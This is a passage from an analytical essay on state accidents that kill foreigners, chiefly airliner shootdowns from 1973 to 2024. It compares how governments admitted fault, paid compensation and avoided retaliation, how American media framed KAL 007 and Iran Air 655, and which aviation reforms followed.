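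Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said that he could not be certain. Ukraine has never formally admitted responsibility, and there is no sign that it has paid the families or punished anyone. Poland did not press the matter hard in public. In 2025 its former president, Andrzej Duda, said that Zelensky had pressed him to blame Russia immediately. The Przewodów strike killed only two people, but it carried a greater risk of a wider war than any of the other seven cases, mainly because the wrong country might have been blamed.

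### A satellite and a treaty that ignores fault

Governments have one treaty that makes a state pay for accidental harm abroad even if it did nothing wrong. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 works as follows:

- A state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the damage happens in space, the victim must prove fault.
- Damage means death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property.
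- The launching state can escape liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. This exception does not apply if the launch itself was unlawful.
- The injured state presents its claim through diplomats, normally within a year. If talks fail for another year, either side can demand a three-member commission. Its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that; otherwise it is a recommendation.

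Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, tested these rules when it went out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The Soviet Union did not deny that the satellite was its own and offered to help with the search, but Canada declined. Canada complained that Moscow had given it no warning and had answered questions about the reactor slowly and incompletely.

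Canada presented its claim one day before the first anniversary of the crash. The search had cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, but Canada asked for only about 6 million, leaving out the salaries and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It still faced a dispute over whether the treaty covered clean-up costs, because the debris had killed nobody and destroyed little. Canada argued that radioactive contamination was itself damage to its property.

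The 1981 settlement of 3 million dollars left that question open. Under the treaty, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers were careless, which would have been almost impossible. But the two governments still argued for two years over what counted as damage, and Canada had no court that could force payment. Even so, Canada got its money much sooner than the families in the Iran Air case.

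### The cases side by side, and what they leave out

| Case and responsible state | Error | First official statement | Time to admission | Payment | Individuals punished | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan Arab 114, 1973, Israel | Misjudged a lost airliner's purpose | Admitted firing, blamed the crew | Same day | Ex gratia | None known | No force; Sadat claimed to have stopped an attack |
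| Cosmos 954, 1978, Soviet Union | Satellite out of control | Did not deny ownership | No denial | C$3 million, ex gratia | None known | None |
| USS Stark, 1987, Iraq | Hit the wrong ship | Regret, with a dispute over the ship's position | 1 day | $27.4 million | Unclear in Iraq; two American officers | None |
| Chinese embassy, 1999, United States | Located the target wrongly | Called it a mistake | Within a day | $32.5 million | One dismissal, six reprimands | Talks suspended; crowds attacked US missions |
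| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001, Ukraine | Missile flew past its target | Denial | About 9 days, later disputed in court | About $15 million, ex gratia | Defence minister lost his post | None |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020, Iran | Took an airliner for a cruise missile | Denial | 3 days | $150,000 a victim offered; amount paid unclear | Launcher's commander reportedly jailed | No force; two legal cases |
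| Przewodów, 2022, Ukraine | Air-defence missile went astray | Blamed Russia | None | None known | None known | None |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024, Russia | Missiles exploded near an airliner | Suggested a bird strike | 9½ months | Agreed, sum secret | None known | Flights suspended |

These eight cases are not a random sample. Four are airliner cases that resemble the main three, and the other four add different weapons and a different treaty. All are well documented, with enough evidence to say which state was responsible. Requiring that evidence probably makes governments look more honest than they are, because it excludes cases where a state successfully hid its part. The list leaves out, for example, the Italian airliner that crashed near the island of Ustica in 1980, killing 81 people. Some Italian judges concluded that a missile had hit it, some experts favoured a bomb, and no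 government has admitted involvement.

The list may also understate retaliation. In November 2011 NATO aircraft mistakenly killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post, and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes to Afghanistan for seven months, until the American secretary of state said she was sorry. No injured state in the table retaliated as severely. The list may also omit accidents that led to war, because historians classify them as causes of the war. When the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana in 1898, a naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain within ten weeks of the explosion. Later studies suggested that a fire in the ship's coal bunker was a more likely cause.

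Most accidental killings across borders are too small to attract this much attention. Air strikes on wrongly identified houses, wedding parties and vehicles have killed many foreign civilians, often in countries whose governments were too weak or too dependent on the attacker to demand much. Including these cases would probably lower the share that ended in substantial payment.

The sample is also small. Including the three main cases, ten of the eleven accidents killed someone, and none led to open military retaliation. If each lethal accident had the same independent chance *p* of provoking retaliation, the chance of seeing none in ten would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. Even a perfectly random sample of ten could therefore not rule out that one lethal accident in four leads to retaliation. The cases are not independent either, since the Soviet Union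 or Russia was responsible for four of the eleven.

Patterns in such a short list can easily mislead. The responsible state admitted what it had done almost at once in the four cases before 2001, but began with a denial or a wrong explanation in all four since then. These cases are weak evidence that states have become less candid, because in 1983 the Soviet Union avoided admitting for five days that it had shot down KAL 007.

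## Why did some states pay and others deny, and why was force so rare?

The responsible state paid in six of the eleven accidents, and Russia has promised to pay Azerbaijan in a seventh. No payment is known for KAL 007, MH17 or the stray missile in Poland. Iran offered money for Ukraine International 752, but it is unclear how much has reached the families. No injured state openly used force in reply.

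Several things might explain why a government admits an accident or pays for it. The evidence may be strong and public, or the government's own forces, rather than a proxy's, may have fired. It may have good relations with the injured state, or face a court that can hear the case. Admitting fault may do it little political harm at home, or the injured state may be able to hurt it.

The table compares the cases on three of these points. The entries for relations and leverage are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably judge two or three of them differently.

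| Case | Relations beforehand | Did another government sue? | Injured side's leverage | Money from the responsible state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libyan Arab 114, 1973 | Enemies | No | Little | Paid |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Cold War rivals | No, but Canada claimed under a treaty | Little | Paid about half the claim |
| KAL 007, 1983 | Enemies | No | Some, mostly unused | None |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Wary partners | No | Much | Paid |
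| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Enemies | Yes | Little | Paid after more than seven years |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Strained | No | Some | Paid |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | Fairly good | No | Some | Paid |
| MH17, 2014 | Bad and getting worse | Yes | Much, but used over the war | None |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Mostly poor | Yes | Little | Offered; amount paid unclear |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Close partners | No | Much, unused | None known |
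| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Partners | No | Some | Agreed, sum secret |

Treating the six explanations as yes-or-no questions gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and eleven cases can fill at most eleven of them. That is too few for any statistical test to separate the causes, but the cases can still contradict an explanation that is too broad.

### Evidence speeds up admissions but does not produce money

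Public evidence seems to explain the timing of several admissions. On the day the Security Council heard a recording of the Soviet pilots, the Soviet Union admitted shooting down KAL 007. Canada's prime minister said that a missile had hit flight 752, and two days later Iran admitted firing at it. Ukraine conceded in 2001 after investigators found warhead pellets in the wreckage of Siberia Airlines flight 1812.

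Governments also tended to admit about as much as outsiders could already show. The Soviet Union admitted shooting down KAL 007 but hid the flight recorders, whose data undercut its claim that the plane was spying. Putin apologised for an incident in Russian airspace long before he said that Russian missiles had caused it. The United States admitted at once that the Vincennes had fired, but it admitted where the ship had been only four years later, after reporting by two news organisations.

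MH17 is the clearest case against this explanation. Investigators published more evidence about it than about almost any other shootdown, yet Russia still denies any part in it. Ukraine has not formally admitted the Przewodów strike either, although Polish experts identified the missile as Ukrainian.

Evidence is even less useful for explaining who paid. There was eventually enough evidence to identify the responsible state in all eleven cases, because that was a condition for including them. The Soviet Union admitted firing at KAL 007 and paid nothing, while Israel and the United States offered money before any outside investigator had finished.

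### Proxies, and what an admission costs at home

Only MH17 involved a proxy force. Russia could deny responsibility more easily because it had lent the launcher to separatists, so investigators had to prove where the launcher came from as well as what it hit. But a state can refuse to pay without having used a proxy, as the Soviet Union did after its own pilot shot down KAL 007.

Russia denied its part in the shooting down of MH17, which involved a borrowed launcher, but later, under the same president, admitted that its own air defences were involved in the accident to the Azerbaijani airliner. The two cases also differ in what an admission required Russia to concede. In the Azerbaijani case, it conceded a failure during a war it openly acknowledged. To admit its part in MH17, it would have had to concede that it had sent heavy weapons and soldiers into Ukraine in 2014, after denying this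 to its own people and everyone else.

The political damage an admission would cause at home probably matters a great deal, but its effect is hard to test. Protesters in Tehran demanded resignations within hours of the Iranian government's admission in January 2020, which suggests that officials had reason to fear making it. In the United States, most people opposed compensating Iranian families, and Reagan's refusal to admit liability was in line with that opinion. These explanations are persuasive partly because they are made after the event, when an observer can always explain a denial by concluding that the truth would have been politically damaging.

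A fairer test would use something observable beforehand, such as whether the government was elected and faced a free press. We would expect such governments to admit a killing quickly, as Israel did in 1973 and the United States did in 1988 and 1999. Two cases don't fit. Saddam Hussein's Iraq expressed regret within a day of hitting the Stark, and Ukraine's elected president blamed Russia in 2022. Elected governments may also admit sooner because their officials leak, in which case this explanation partly overlaps with the one about evidence.

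### Hostility and courts

Hostility slows payment and affects its wording, but it does not prevent payment. Israel paid the families of the Libyan Arab 114 victims while it was formally at war with several Arab states. The United States paid Iran after years without diplomatic relations, though the agreement took seven steps at a single meeting, which friendly states would probably not have needed. By contrast, Poland was among Ukraine's closest supporters in 2022, yet no payment for the two men killed has come to light.

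Governments brought international suits over Iran Air 655, MH17 and Ukraine International 752, and two of those three cases have produced no confirmed full payment from the responsible state. Israel, Iraq, Ukraine in 2001 and the United States in 1999 all paid without an international suit against them. This pattern likely arises because governments sue when they can't get a settlement, so the low rate of payment among court cases is weak evidence about whether courts help.

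Iran Air 655 suggests that a lawsuit can help even if the court never rules on who was right. Iran's suit gave American lawyers lawful access to the Judgment Fund, and it gave Iran something to trade, since Iran could offer to withdraw it. The suit was useful because the United States was already willing to pay. Russia, which has shown no such willingness over MH17, has used its appeal to put off an order to negotiate.

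### Leverage has to be tied to payment

Iraq paid $739,199 for each sailor killed aboard the Stark. The United States paid an average of $249,194 for each Iranian victim of flight 655, about a third as much even before adjusting for inflation. Higher American wages would explain part of the gap, but Iraq also needed American goodwill during its war with Iran, while the United States needed very little from Tehran.

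Leverage could also explain Azerbaijan's settlement. By 2025 Russia had few friendly neighbours left, and Azerbaijan could make trade and diplomacy awkward for it.

Having leverage is not enough to make a state pay. Reagan could have withheld grain sales to the Soviet Union after KAL 007 was shot down in 1983, but chose not to. The European Union's 2014 sanctions were costly, but because they were tied to the war in Ukraine, they gave Russia little reason to pay the MH17 families. Poland could have pressed Ukraine harder than anyone, since much of Ukraine's military aid crossed Polish territory, but it wanted Ukraine to keep fighting.

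Israel paid Libya and the United States paid Iran, though Libya and Iran had almost no power to hurt them. Both payers probably cared more about what others thought of them. American officials said they hoped to improve their country's image among Muslims, and Israel had allies to reassure after killing more than a hundred people in an airliner. A government may pay an enemy that can't force it to because it wants to look decent to third parties.

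### What eleven cases cannot separate

The MH17 case involved a proxy, bad relations, an undeclared war that Russia did not want to admit, and sanctions imposed for a different purpose. Any one of these might have been enough to prevent payment. No other case has all but one of these features, so we cannot tell what Russia would have done if one had been absent.

The Soviet Union or Russia was also responsible for two of the three accidents that ended with no known payment. That might reflect a habit of secrecy in one country's security services, or it might equally be because both accidents came during bitter confrontations with the West. Moscow did pay for Cosmos 954 and promised money for Azerbaijan, but both cases came in calmer relationships, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

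The domestic political damage from confessing is just as hard to separate from the strength of the evidence. A government that expects journalists to find out the truth has less to lose by confessing early, because it would otherwise be caught later. The American admission in 1988 fits both explanations equally well.

### Did the injured states believe it was a mistake?

Believing that a killing was a mistake did not reliably soften a state's response. American intelligence analysts thought soon after the KAL 007 shootdown that the Soviets had made a mistake, yet Reagan publicly called it a massacre. His sanctions were still mild, either because the analysts' private view restrained him or because he did not want to lose the arms talks.

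*MH17 Tragedy* (Isa 2015) notes that by 22 July 2014, American intelligence officials had said the separatists probably shot down MH17 by mistake. EU governments still agreed on their big sanctions package a week later, mostly because of the war. President Aliyev of Azerbaijan likewise said within days of the crash of flight 8243 that he was not accusing Russia of shooting on purpose. He objected to claims that birds or exploding gas cylinders were to blame.

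States that did not believe the killing was an accident did not respond with force either. Many Iranian leaders seem to have thought that the Vincennes fired deliberately, and Chinese officials did not accept the American explanation that the CIA had used a bad map. Iran went to the Security Council and then to court. China suspended talks and let crowds stone the American embassy.

Whether an injured government believes the killing was a mistake may affect the later quarrel more than the choice between war and peace. A government that accepts the mistake can still be furious about a lie, and it can keep demanding an admission after the killing itself is no longer in doubt. Kirkpatrick's complaint about the Soviet cover-up in 1983 was much like Aliyev's about the Russian one in 2024.

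### How American news reported two similar shootdowns

Most people learn from the news whether a foreign killing was a mistake, and the news may rely on what their own government says. In a 1991 study in the Journal of Communication, the political scientist Robert Entman compared how Time, Newsweek, The New York Times, The Washington Post and the CBS evening news covered KAL 007 and Iran Air 655.

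KAL 007 got far more space. The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* gives Entman's counts for the two weeks after each shootdown:

| | KAL 007 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Time and Newsweek | 51 | 20 |
| Articles in The New York Times | 286 | 102 |

Entman argued that the two stories also had different "frames", meaning that journalists selected and stressed different parts of similar events. Coverage of KAL 007 focused on the Soviet Union's guilt as a nation, while coverage of Iran Air 655 focused on how hard it is to operate complicated weapons. Newsweek's cover in 1983 read "Murder in the Air". In 1988 its headline was "Why it happened", and Time's cover that week was about travel to Mars.

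He measured the difference by counting words. Terms such as "barbaric", "murder" and "brutal" counted towards a deliberate act, and terms such as "tragic", "mistaken" and "understandable" towards a mistake. He also compared "attack" with "tragedy", and phrases that made the victims vivid, such as "loved ones", with flatter ones, such as "passengers". Isa reprints the results for The New York Times from Entman's later book, *Projections of Power* (2003):

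| Share of the coded terms | KAL 007 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, not mistaken | 92.9% | 23.1% |
| Attack, not tragedy | 67.3% | 48.4% |
| Humanizing, not neutral | 48.4% | 39.3% |

The 48.4% appears for two different measures, which may be a copying error. The gap on deliberateness is so wide that this hardly matters.

The word lists are crude. They count "kill" as a sign of a deliberate act, although people also kill by mistake, and "justified" as a sign of a mistake, although people usually use it to defend a deliberate decision. Some of the gap in coverage was also deserved, because the two events differed in ways that would have changed even honest reporting. KAL 007 carried more than 60 Americans, and the Soviet story changed almost daily, which led to more articles. The Soviet commanders also had hours to check what they were shooting at, while the Vincennes crew had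 minutes in the middle of a gun battle.

But the gap on deliberateness is hard to excuse entirely. In 1983 the newspaper's language matched Reagan's public statements rather than his own analysts' conclusions. Its editorials were no more consistent. One on KAL 007 declared that there was "no conceivable excuse for any nation shooting down a harmless airliner", but five years later another found it hard to see what the Navy could have done differently. Herman's *Civilian Plane Shoot Downs and International in Justice* also cites one from 1973, which held that "no useful purpose" would come of an acrimonious debate over blame for the Libyan airliner that Israel had shot down.

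MH17 helps show whether journalists were following their government or just condemning an enemy. Isa adapted Entman's categories and applied them to 53 news stories in The New York Times and 25 in The Moscow Times, an English-language paper, published between 17 July and 10 September 2014. He judged each story in context and had a second person check about a quarter of them. The New York Times implied Russian guilt in 58.5% of its stories, compared with 12% in The Moscow Times. Yet only one of the 53 New York Times stories presented the shootdown as deliberate, and three presented it as a mistake.

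Relations with Russia were terrible that summer, so if hostility alone had shaped the coverage, there would have been more talk of murder. American officials had said that it was probably a mistake, and the paper did not dispute this. It cited unnamed American officials 41 times and unnamed Russian officials twice. That supports the idea that reporters take their cue from officials, though Isa's method differs too much from Entman's for a close comparison of percentages. Isa's test for Russian guilt was also easy to meet, since phrases such as "pro-Russian separatists" could count towards it even though they accurately described the separatists.

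Governments also adjust their public rhetoric to suit the circumstances. Isa notes that Moscow reacted to Iran Air 655 with a short, mild statement. The abuse it had taken over KAL 007 gave it ample excuse to call the Americans murderers, but relations were improving in 1988 and it did not.

A similar complaint about coverage arose in 2026, when a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab during the American and Israeli war against Iran. *Legitimacy Threat and Victimhood*, a comparison of Western and Middle Eastern reporting, attributes the strike to an American Tomahawk and puts the dead at more than 175. It criticises a New York Times headline for leaving out who fired. Outlook India's *Saying Everything, Except Who Did It* contrasts such wording with a blunter headline in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which reported that an American inquiry had found the United States likely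 responsible. A vague headline can also be ordinary caution before anyone has proved anything. A handful of examples is too small a sample to distinguish caution from bias, and is weaker evidence than Entman's counts, which had faults but covered two full weeks.

### What experiments show about anger and revenge

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed television news reports of invented terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Some reports described cyber attacks and others conventional ones. According to PoliSciData's summary, cyber attacks led to strong calls for military strikes only when they killed people, and anger was the main link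 between the deaths and the wish to retaliate.

Shootdowns kill people, so this finding would predict strong public demands for force after them. But terrorists mean to kill, and the experiment did not test whether the same deaths cause less anger when people hear they were a mistake.

Uncertainty about the culprit may matter as well. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin varied the type of attack, the damage, and the certainty and timing of the attribution. They argue that certainty and timing affect support for retaliation more than the amount of damage or whether the attackers used computers or missiles. Late and doubtful attribution probably weakens that support, which would have made a military response to MH17 less likely. The official investigators took nearly four years to name the Russian brigade, and by then the public was angry about other things.

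People sometimes judge an unintended harm to be intentional, so calling a killing a mistake may calm them less than governments hope. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knows that it will affect the environment and says he does not care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although his state of mind was the same in both versions.

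This "Knobe effect" may help explain why relatives so often reject the word "accident". It applies less well to the Vincennes crew, who did not know that the aircraft they shot down carried passengers. It applies better to officials who left Tehran's airspace open while their launchers were on alert, or who lent out a Buk without a way to recognise airliners, because they could see a risk and accepted it. Even so, the chairman knew the harm would happen, not just that it might.

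The experiment most relevant to shootdowns would describe the same airliner and death toll to every participant. Some would then read that the responsible government admitted the shootdown immediately, others that it issued a denial that later proved false, and others that there was evidence of a deliberate attack. The results would show whether people want to punish the killing or the lie. But the experiment would still measure survey opinions, while a few officials decide whether to use force, and they also have to consider what would happen next.

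### Unwilling or unable to hit back

A state may refrain from force because it rejects a usable military option or because it has none. If governments hold back because they accept that accidents happen, they may also hold back after other kinds of accident. But if they hold back only because they are weak, a stronger victim state won't show the same restraint.

A strong state has good reasons to choose restraint. Suppose two states follow tit for tat, cooperating until the other does harm and then answering in kind. A single accident can start an endless feud, because the state that caused it sees the retaliation as a fresh wrong and retaliates in turn. Now suppose that each state forgives with probability *g* whenever it is due to retaliate. The expected number of retaliations is then (1 − *g*)/*g*, which is three if the chance of forgiveness is one in four and one if the chance is even.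 Real governments are not this mechanical, but a leader who suspects a mistake has reason to worry that retaliating will set off further retaliation.

Most of the injured states, however, could not have used force without unacceptable losses or risks. The United States could not have attacked Soviet forces in 1983 without risking nuclear war, and South Korea was in no position to attack them. Iran had lost much of its effective navy by July 1988. China could not have punished the American air force over Yugoslavia, and Azerbaijan would have lost a war with Russia. Ten days after MH17 was shot down, the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, dropped the idea of sending an armed mission even to secure the crash site, because he thought such a force could not realistically gain the upper hand there.

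A state can also hold back both because it is weak and because it chooses to. Rafsanjani argued against quick retaliation on the ground that Iran had the world's sympathy, but Iran was losing a war at the time. Weakness is more likely to prevent open attacks than secret ones, which is partly why the suspicion that Iran ordered the Lockerbie bombing has lasted.

That leaves three lethal accidents in which the injured side clearly could have used force and borne the consequences: the United States after the Stark, Russia after Siberia Airlines 1812, and Poland and its NATO allies after Przewodów. In all three, the responsible state was a partner or at least not an enemy. The United States was leaning towards Iraq, Russia was on fairly good terms with Ukraine in 2001, and Poland was helping to arm the country whose missile had gone astray.

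This makes the record weaker evidence that retaliation is rare. The absence of retaliation in ten lethal accidents was compatible with a true retaliation rate, *p*, as high as about 26%. If only three of the ten were real opportunities to retaliate, the chance of no retaliation is (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 63%. Ukraine International 752 could count as a fourth, since Britain had the means to strike Iran, though few of the dead were British. Including it lowers the upper limit only to about 53%.

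None of the eleven cases shows what a strong state does when a weak enemy kills many of its citizens by mistake. The closest accident outside the list is the sinking of the Maine in 1898. The United States was much stronger than Spain and already angry about Spanish rule in Cuba, and many Americans believed that Spain had blown up the ship. The quarrel over Cuba might have led to war anyway, but neither weakness nor a belief that the sinking was an accident restrained the United States.

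## Did any response make later shootdowns less likely?

Reforms followed each of the three main cases. Injured states and international bodies made most of them, while the governments whose forces had fired did little, except for the United States after Iran Air 655. Punishment had little to do with any of the reforms, and only some of them addressed the error that had killed people.

### Satellite navigation after KAL 007

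On 16 September 1983 the White House announced that civil aircraft could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system, once it was working. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (Speakes, 1983) gave 1988 as the expected date.

It is doubtful that the shootdown of KAL 007 brought GPS to civilians sooner, though many later accounts, such as Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014), say it did. According to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, the 1973 order that set up the programme already required its designers to consider civilian needs, and a plan from July 1974 included an open signal for civilian and military users. The military also kept the civilian signal inaccurate until 2000. Ending this policy improved the signal's accuracy from 300 metres to 20, according to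 Time. Reagan's offer of GPS to civilians after the shootdown therefore promised little that was new, though it may have made civilian access harder to withdraw.

GPS might not have saved KAL 007, because the airliner already had working navigation units and its autopilot was not following them. Better navigation equipment does not prevent a pilot from leaving the autopilot in the wrong mode, although a moving map in the cockpit would have made the mistake easier to notice.

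The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1983* (2024) lists a redesign of autopilot controls and new American procedures for tracking aircraft that leave Alaska, two changes that addressed the cause more directly. The entry credits Wikipedia, so it is weak evidence. But the tracking change makes sense, because a military radar in Alaska had tracked KAL 007 off course and nobody had warned the crew.

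None of this dealt with the Soviet side of the accident, where commanders fired without identifying the aircraft. On 7 September Speakes quoted a Soviet commentator who wrote that his country would keep acting "in compliance with Soviet laws" against intruders. But in 1985 Moscow agreed with the United States and Japan to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific, so that controllers could ask each other about an unknown aircraft. The sanctions may have helped a little, since Aeroflot got its American flights back only after this agreement, though relations were already improving under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

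### What the US Navy changed after Iran Air 655

Fogarty's inquiry led the responsible state to look for faults in its own equipment and procedures. The U.S. Department of Defense report proposed remedies for several of them:

- The device that read transponder codes had stayed pointed at the airfield. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make it follow the selected aircraft automatically.
- The large screens could not show altitude. He asked the Navy to consider adding it.
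- Local directives told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Central Command said it would correct them.
- Crews had little practice at telling airliners from attackers. Fogarty suggested that in live missile exercises some target drones should fly like airliners and send civilian codes.
- Airliners crossed the Gulf at heights where a warship might take them for attackers. He wanted ICAO to revise the routes and tell flights to climb to 25,000 feet over land first.

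These are sensible remedies for the wrong code and the mistaken belief that the airliner was descending, but they may have missed another cause. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* supports the explanation that Rogers received a report about a Navy jet instead of the airliner because of a mix-up over track numbers. Fogarty's published recommendations for Aegis do not cover the reuse of track numbers.

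He also advised against any change to the rules of engagement, so American captains could still fire first.

Training did change, at least for a while. The Los Angeles Times article *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach* explained that crews bound for the Gulf mostly rehearsed situations that earlier ships had reported. The Vincennes crew had practised for mines and for an attack like the one on the Stark, but hardly at all for an unidentified aircraft in a civilian air lane. After the shootdown, crews began to practise looking up airline schedules and listening to civilian air traffic control, which was useful but again prepared them for the Navy's most recent accident.

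The threat of a penalty does not seem to have prompted these reforms. The Navy disciplined nobody. The government arranged to pay the families from a general fund, not the Navy's budget, so the payments gave Navy officers little reason to buy better displays.

No American warship is known to have shot down an airliner since the Vincennes destroyed Iran Air 655 in July 1988. It is unclear how much the reforms contributed, because the Iran-Iraq war ended the following month and American ships have rarely faced gunboats and airliners at the same time since. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg, which uses Aegis as the Vincennes did, misidentified an American fighter and shot it down over the Red Sea.

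### Warnings about war zones after MH17

After MH17, ICAO and the airlines concentrated on keeping airliners away from missiles. ICAO's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023) describes an online repository that ICAO opened in 2015, where states could post warnings about dangerous airspace. States posted less and less, partly because governments and airlines were sharing the information elsewhere. ICAO replaced the repository with a page of links, and by the end of 2017 it had dropped that too.

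The manual has lasted longer. ICAO restricted access to it at first, then made it public in 2018. It covers when governments should warn airlines or close airspace, and how airlines should judge the danger for themselves.

This guidance would probably have prevented the MH17 deaths if Ukraine and the airlines had followed it in 2014. But it relies heavily on the government that controls the airspace, which may be busy fighting and may not want to lose the traffic or admit the danger. Iran left its airspace open in January 2020, more than a year after ICAO published a public version of the guidance, and its forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752.

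Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on that flight, then set up the Safer Skies Initiative to improve the sharing of warnings. Its committee helped ICAO revise the manual in 2023, adding advice on when to close and reopen airspace. In an April 2025 statement, Transport Canada reported some improvements in practice, including governments issuing warnings on behalf of their neighbours. Fifty states endorsed the statement. Russia, Iran and the United States are not listed among them, but this may mean little, since Morocco hosted the meeting and is not listed either.

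Punishment had no visible role in any of this work. The guidance reduces the number of airliners within range of missiles, which can work even if a missile crew is careless or the launcher's owner denies everything. It doesn't help the crew identify its target. The guidance failed to protect the Azerbaijani airliner that Russian missiles damaged near Grozny in December 2024.

ICAO does not think the problem is under control. Its secretary general warned of growing danger from long-range weapons and the jamming of satellite navigation, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Warns of Increasing Risks to Civil Aircraft* (2026). In September 2026, ICAO again asked governments for stronger commitments, according to ATC News' *ICAO statement on the safety and security of international civil aviation* (2026).

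### How often does it happen?

There is no official count of these shootdowns by decade. The table below combines press lists, including those from VINnews and DW, and adds the shootdowns since 2014. It includes an airliner only if it was on an international flight, someone aboard died, and the weapon belonged to a state's forces or came from a state, as the MH17 launcher did.

| Decade | Airliners | Deaths | Flights |
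|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 2 | 110 | Libyan Arab 114; a Korean airliner in 1978 |
| 1980s | 2 | 559 | KAL 007; Iran Air 655 |
| 1990s | 0 | 0 | |
| 2000s | 1 | 78 | Siberia Airlines 1812 |
| 2010s | 1 | 298 | MH17 |
| 2020s so far | 2 | 214 | Ukraine International 752; Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 |

The totals depend on the counting rules. The table leaves out domestic flights, such as the Afghan airliner that guerrillas shot down in April 1988, killing 29 people. It also leaves out the Georgian airliners that rebels attacked in 1993, although CTV News includes them. Someone who thinks Russia was behind those rebels would count more than zero cases for the 1990s.

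Professional counts have gaps too. Carrier Management (2014) cited an aviation consultancy that had counted 19 live-fire attacks since 1967, not including MH17. But it dated the latest to January 1999, which overlooks Siberia Airlines 1812.

Each half of the period from January 1970 to October 2026 contains four of the eight shootdowns, so the number per year has not changed. But airline departures grew from roughly 10 million in 1970 to nearly 40 million in 2019. The later half probably had about twice as many flights, so the risk per flight roughly halved.

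That fall could easily be chance. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, each shootdown would have had a two-in-three chance of falling in the later half. The probability that no more than four of the eight would do so is

Σ C(8, *k*) × (2/3)^*k* × (1/3)^(8−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

which comes to about 26%. Total flights are also a poor measure of exposure, because hardly any airliner passes near an air-defence crew that expects an attack. Nobody seems to have counted the flights that do.

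The type of attack has changed more clearly. Fighters carried out the attacks of 1973, 1978 and 1983, but all five shootdowns since then involved missiles fired from the ground or from a ship. If fighter attacks had been equally likely throughout the period, the chance that the other two would both come before KAL 007 would be about 6%. This is the best sign in the figures that a reform may have worked, because Article 3 bis and ICAO's interception procedures are aimed at pilots who can fly alongside an aircraft and look at it. According to ICAO's manual, airliners often lose radio contact, and these procedures normally resolve the problem.

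But the Cold War also ended, and better navigation meant that aircraft strayed off course less often. Fighter attacks on smaller civilian aircraft did not stop completely. In 1996, Cuban fighters deliberately shot down two light planes from Florida. If the treaty clause helped, it did so without setting any penalty.

Missile crews on the ground usually see only a radar return. ICAO's manual warns that longer ranges and more automated target selection may increase the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft.

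### Did impunity make governments careless?

Reagan linked prevention to punishment from the start. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on the Soviet Attack* of 17 September, Reagan (1983) recalled that he had urged the world to make sure such an atrocity never happened again. He then asked other countries not to accept Aeroflot as a normal airline until the Soviets met the demand for justice. The argument is that a government which expects no serious penalty will take too little care, because other people suffer most of the harm. For example, it will leave airspace open during a battle or lend out a launcher without a way to recognise airliners.

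The figures give this argument some support. The Soviet Union or Russia was responsible for four of the eight shootdowns in the table, and neither is known to have paid anything to the families of those killed on KAL 007 or MH17. Israel, the United States and Ukraine each paid after one shootdown and have not shot down another international airliner.

There are other explanations. The Soviet Union had very long borders and a huge air-defence force, and Russia has been involved in a war next door since 2014. Concern for its reputation may also lead a government both to pay and to take more care to prevent another accident. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. We also can't tell from them what a heavy and reliable penalty would do, because no government has ever faced one.

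The counterargument to blaming impunity is that most of these errors came from fear and poor identification, which punishing people afterward does not prevent. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the inquiry attributed the Vincennes's error to jitters after the gun battle. The crew had trained on Aegis for a year but had never been in combat before. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

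Fear explains the decision to fire better than it explains how the crew came to be in that position. In most of the cases, someone had made an earlier decision with plenty of time to think:

| Case | Error at the moment of firing | Earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| KAL 007 | Commanders took it for a spy plane | Laws that told border forces to fire without first requiring identification |
| Iran Air 655 | The crew thought a fighter was attacking | Sending a ship near a busy airport with little practice at recognising airliners |
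| Siberia Airlines 1812 | The missile flew past its target | Testing a long-range missile within reach of an air route |
| MH17 | The crew probably took it for a military aircraft | Lending a launcher without a way to recognise airliners |
| Ukraine International 752 | The operator took it for a cruise missile | Leaving Tehran's airspace open |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Missiles meant for drones exploded nearby | Letting airliners approach Grozny during a drone attack |

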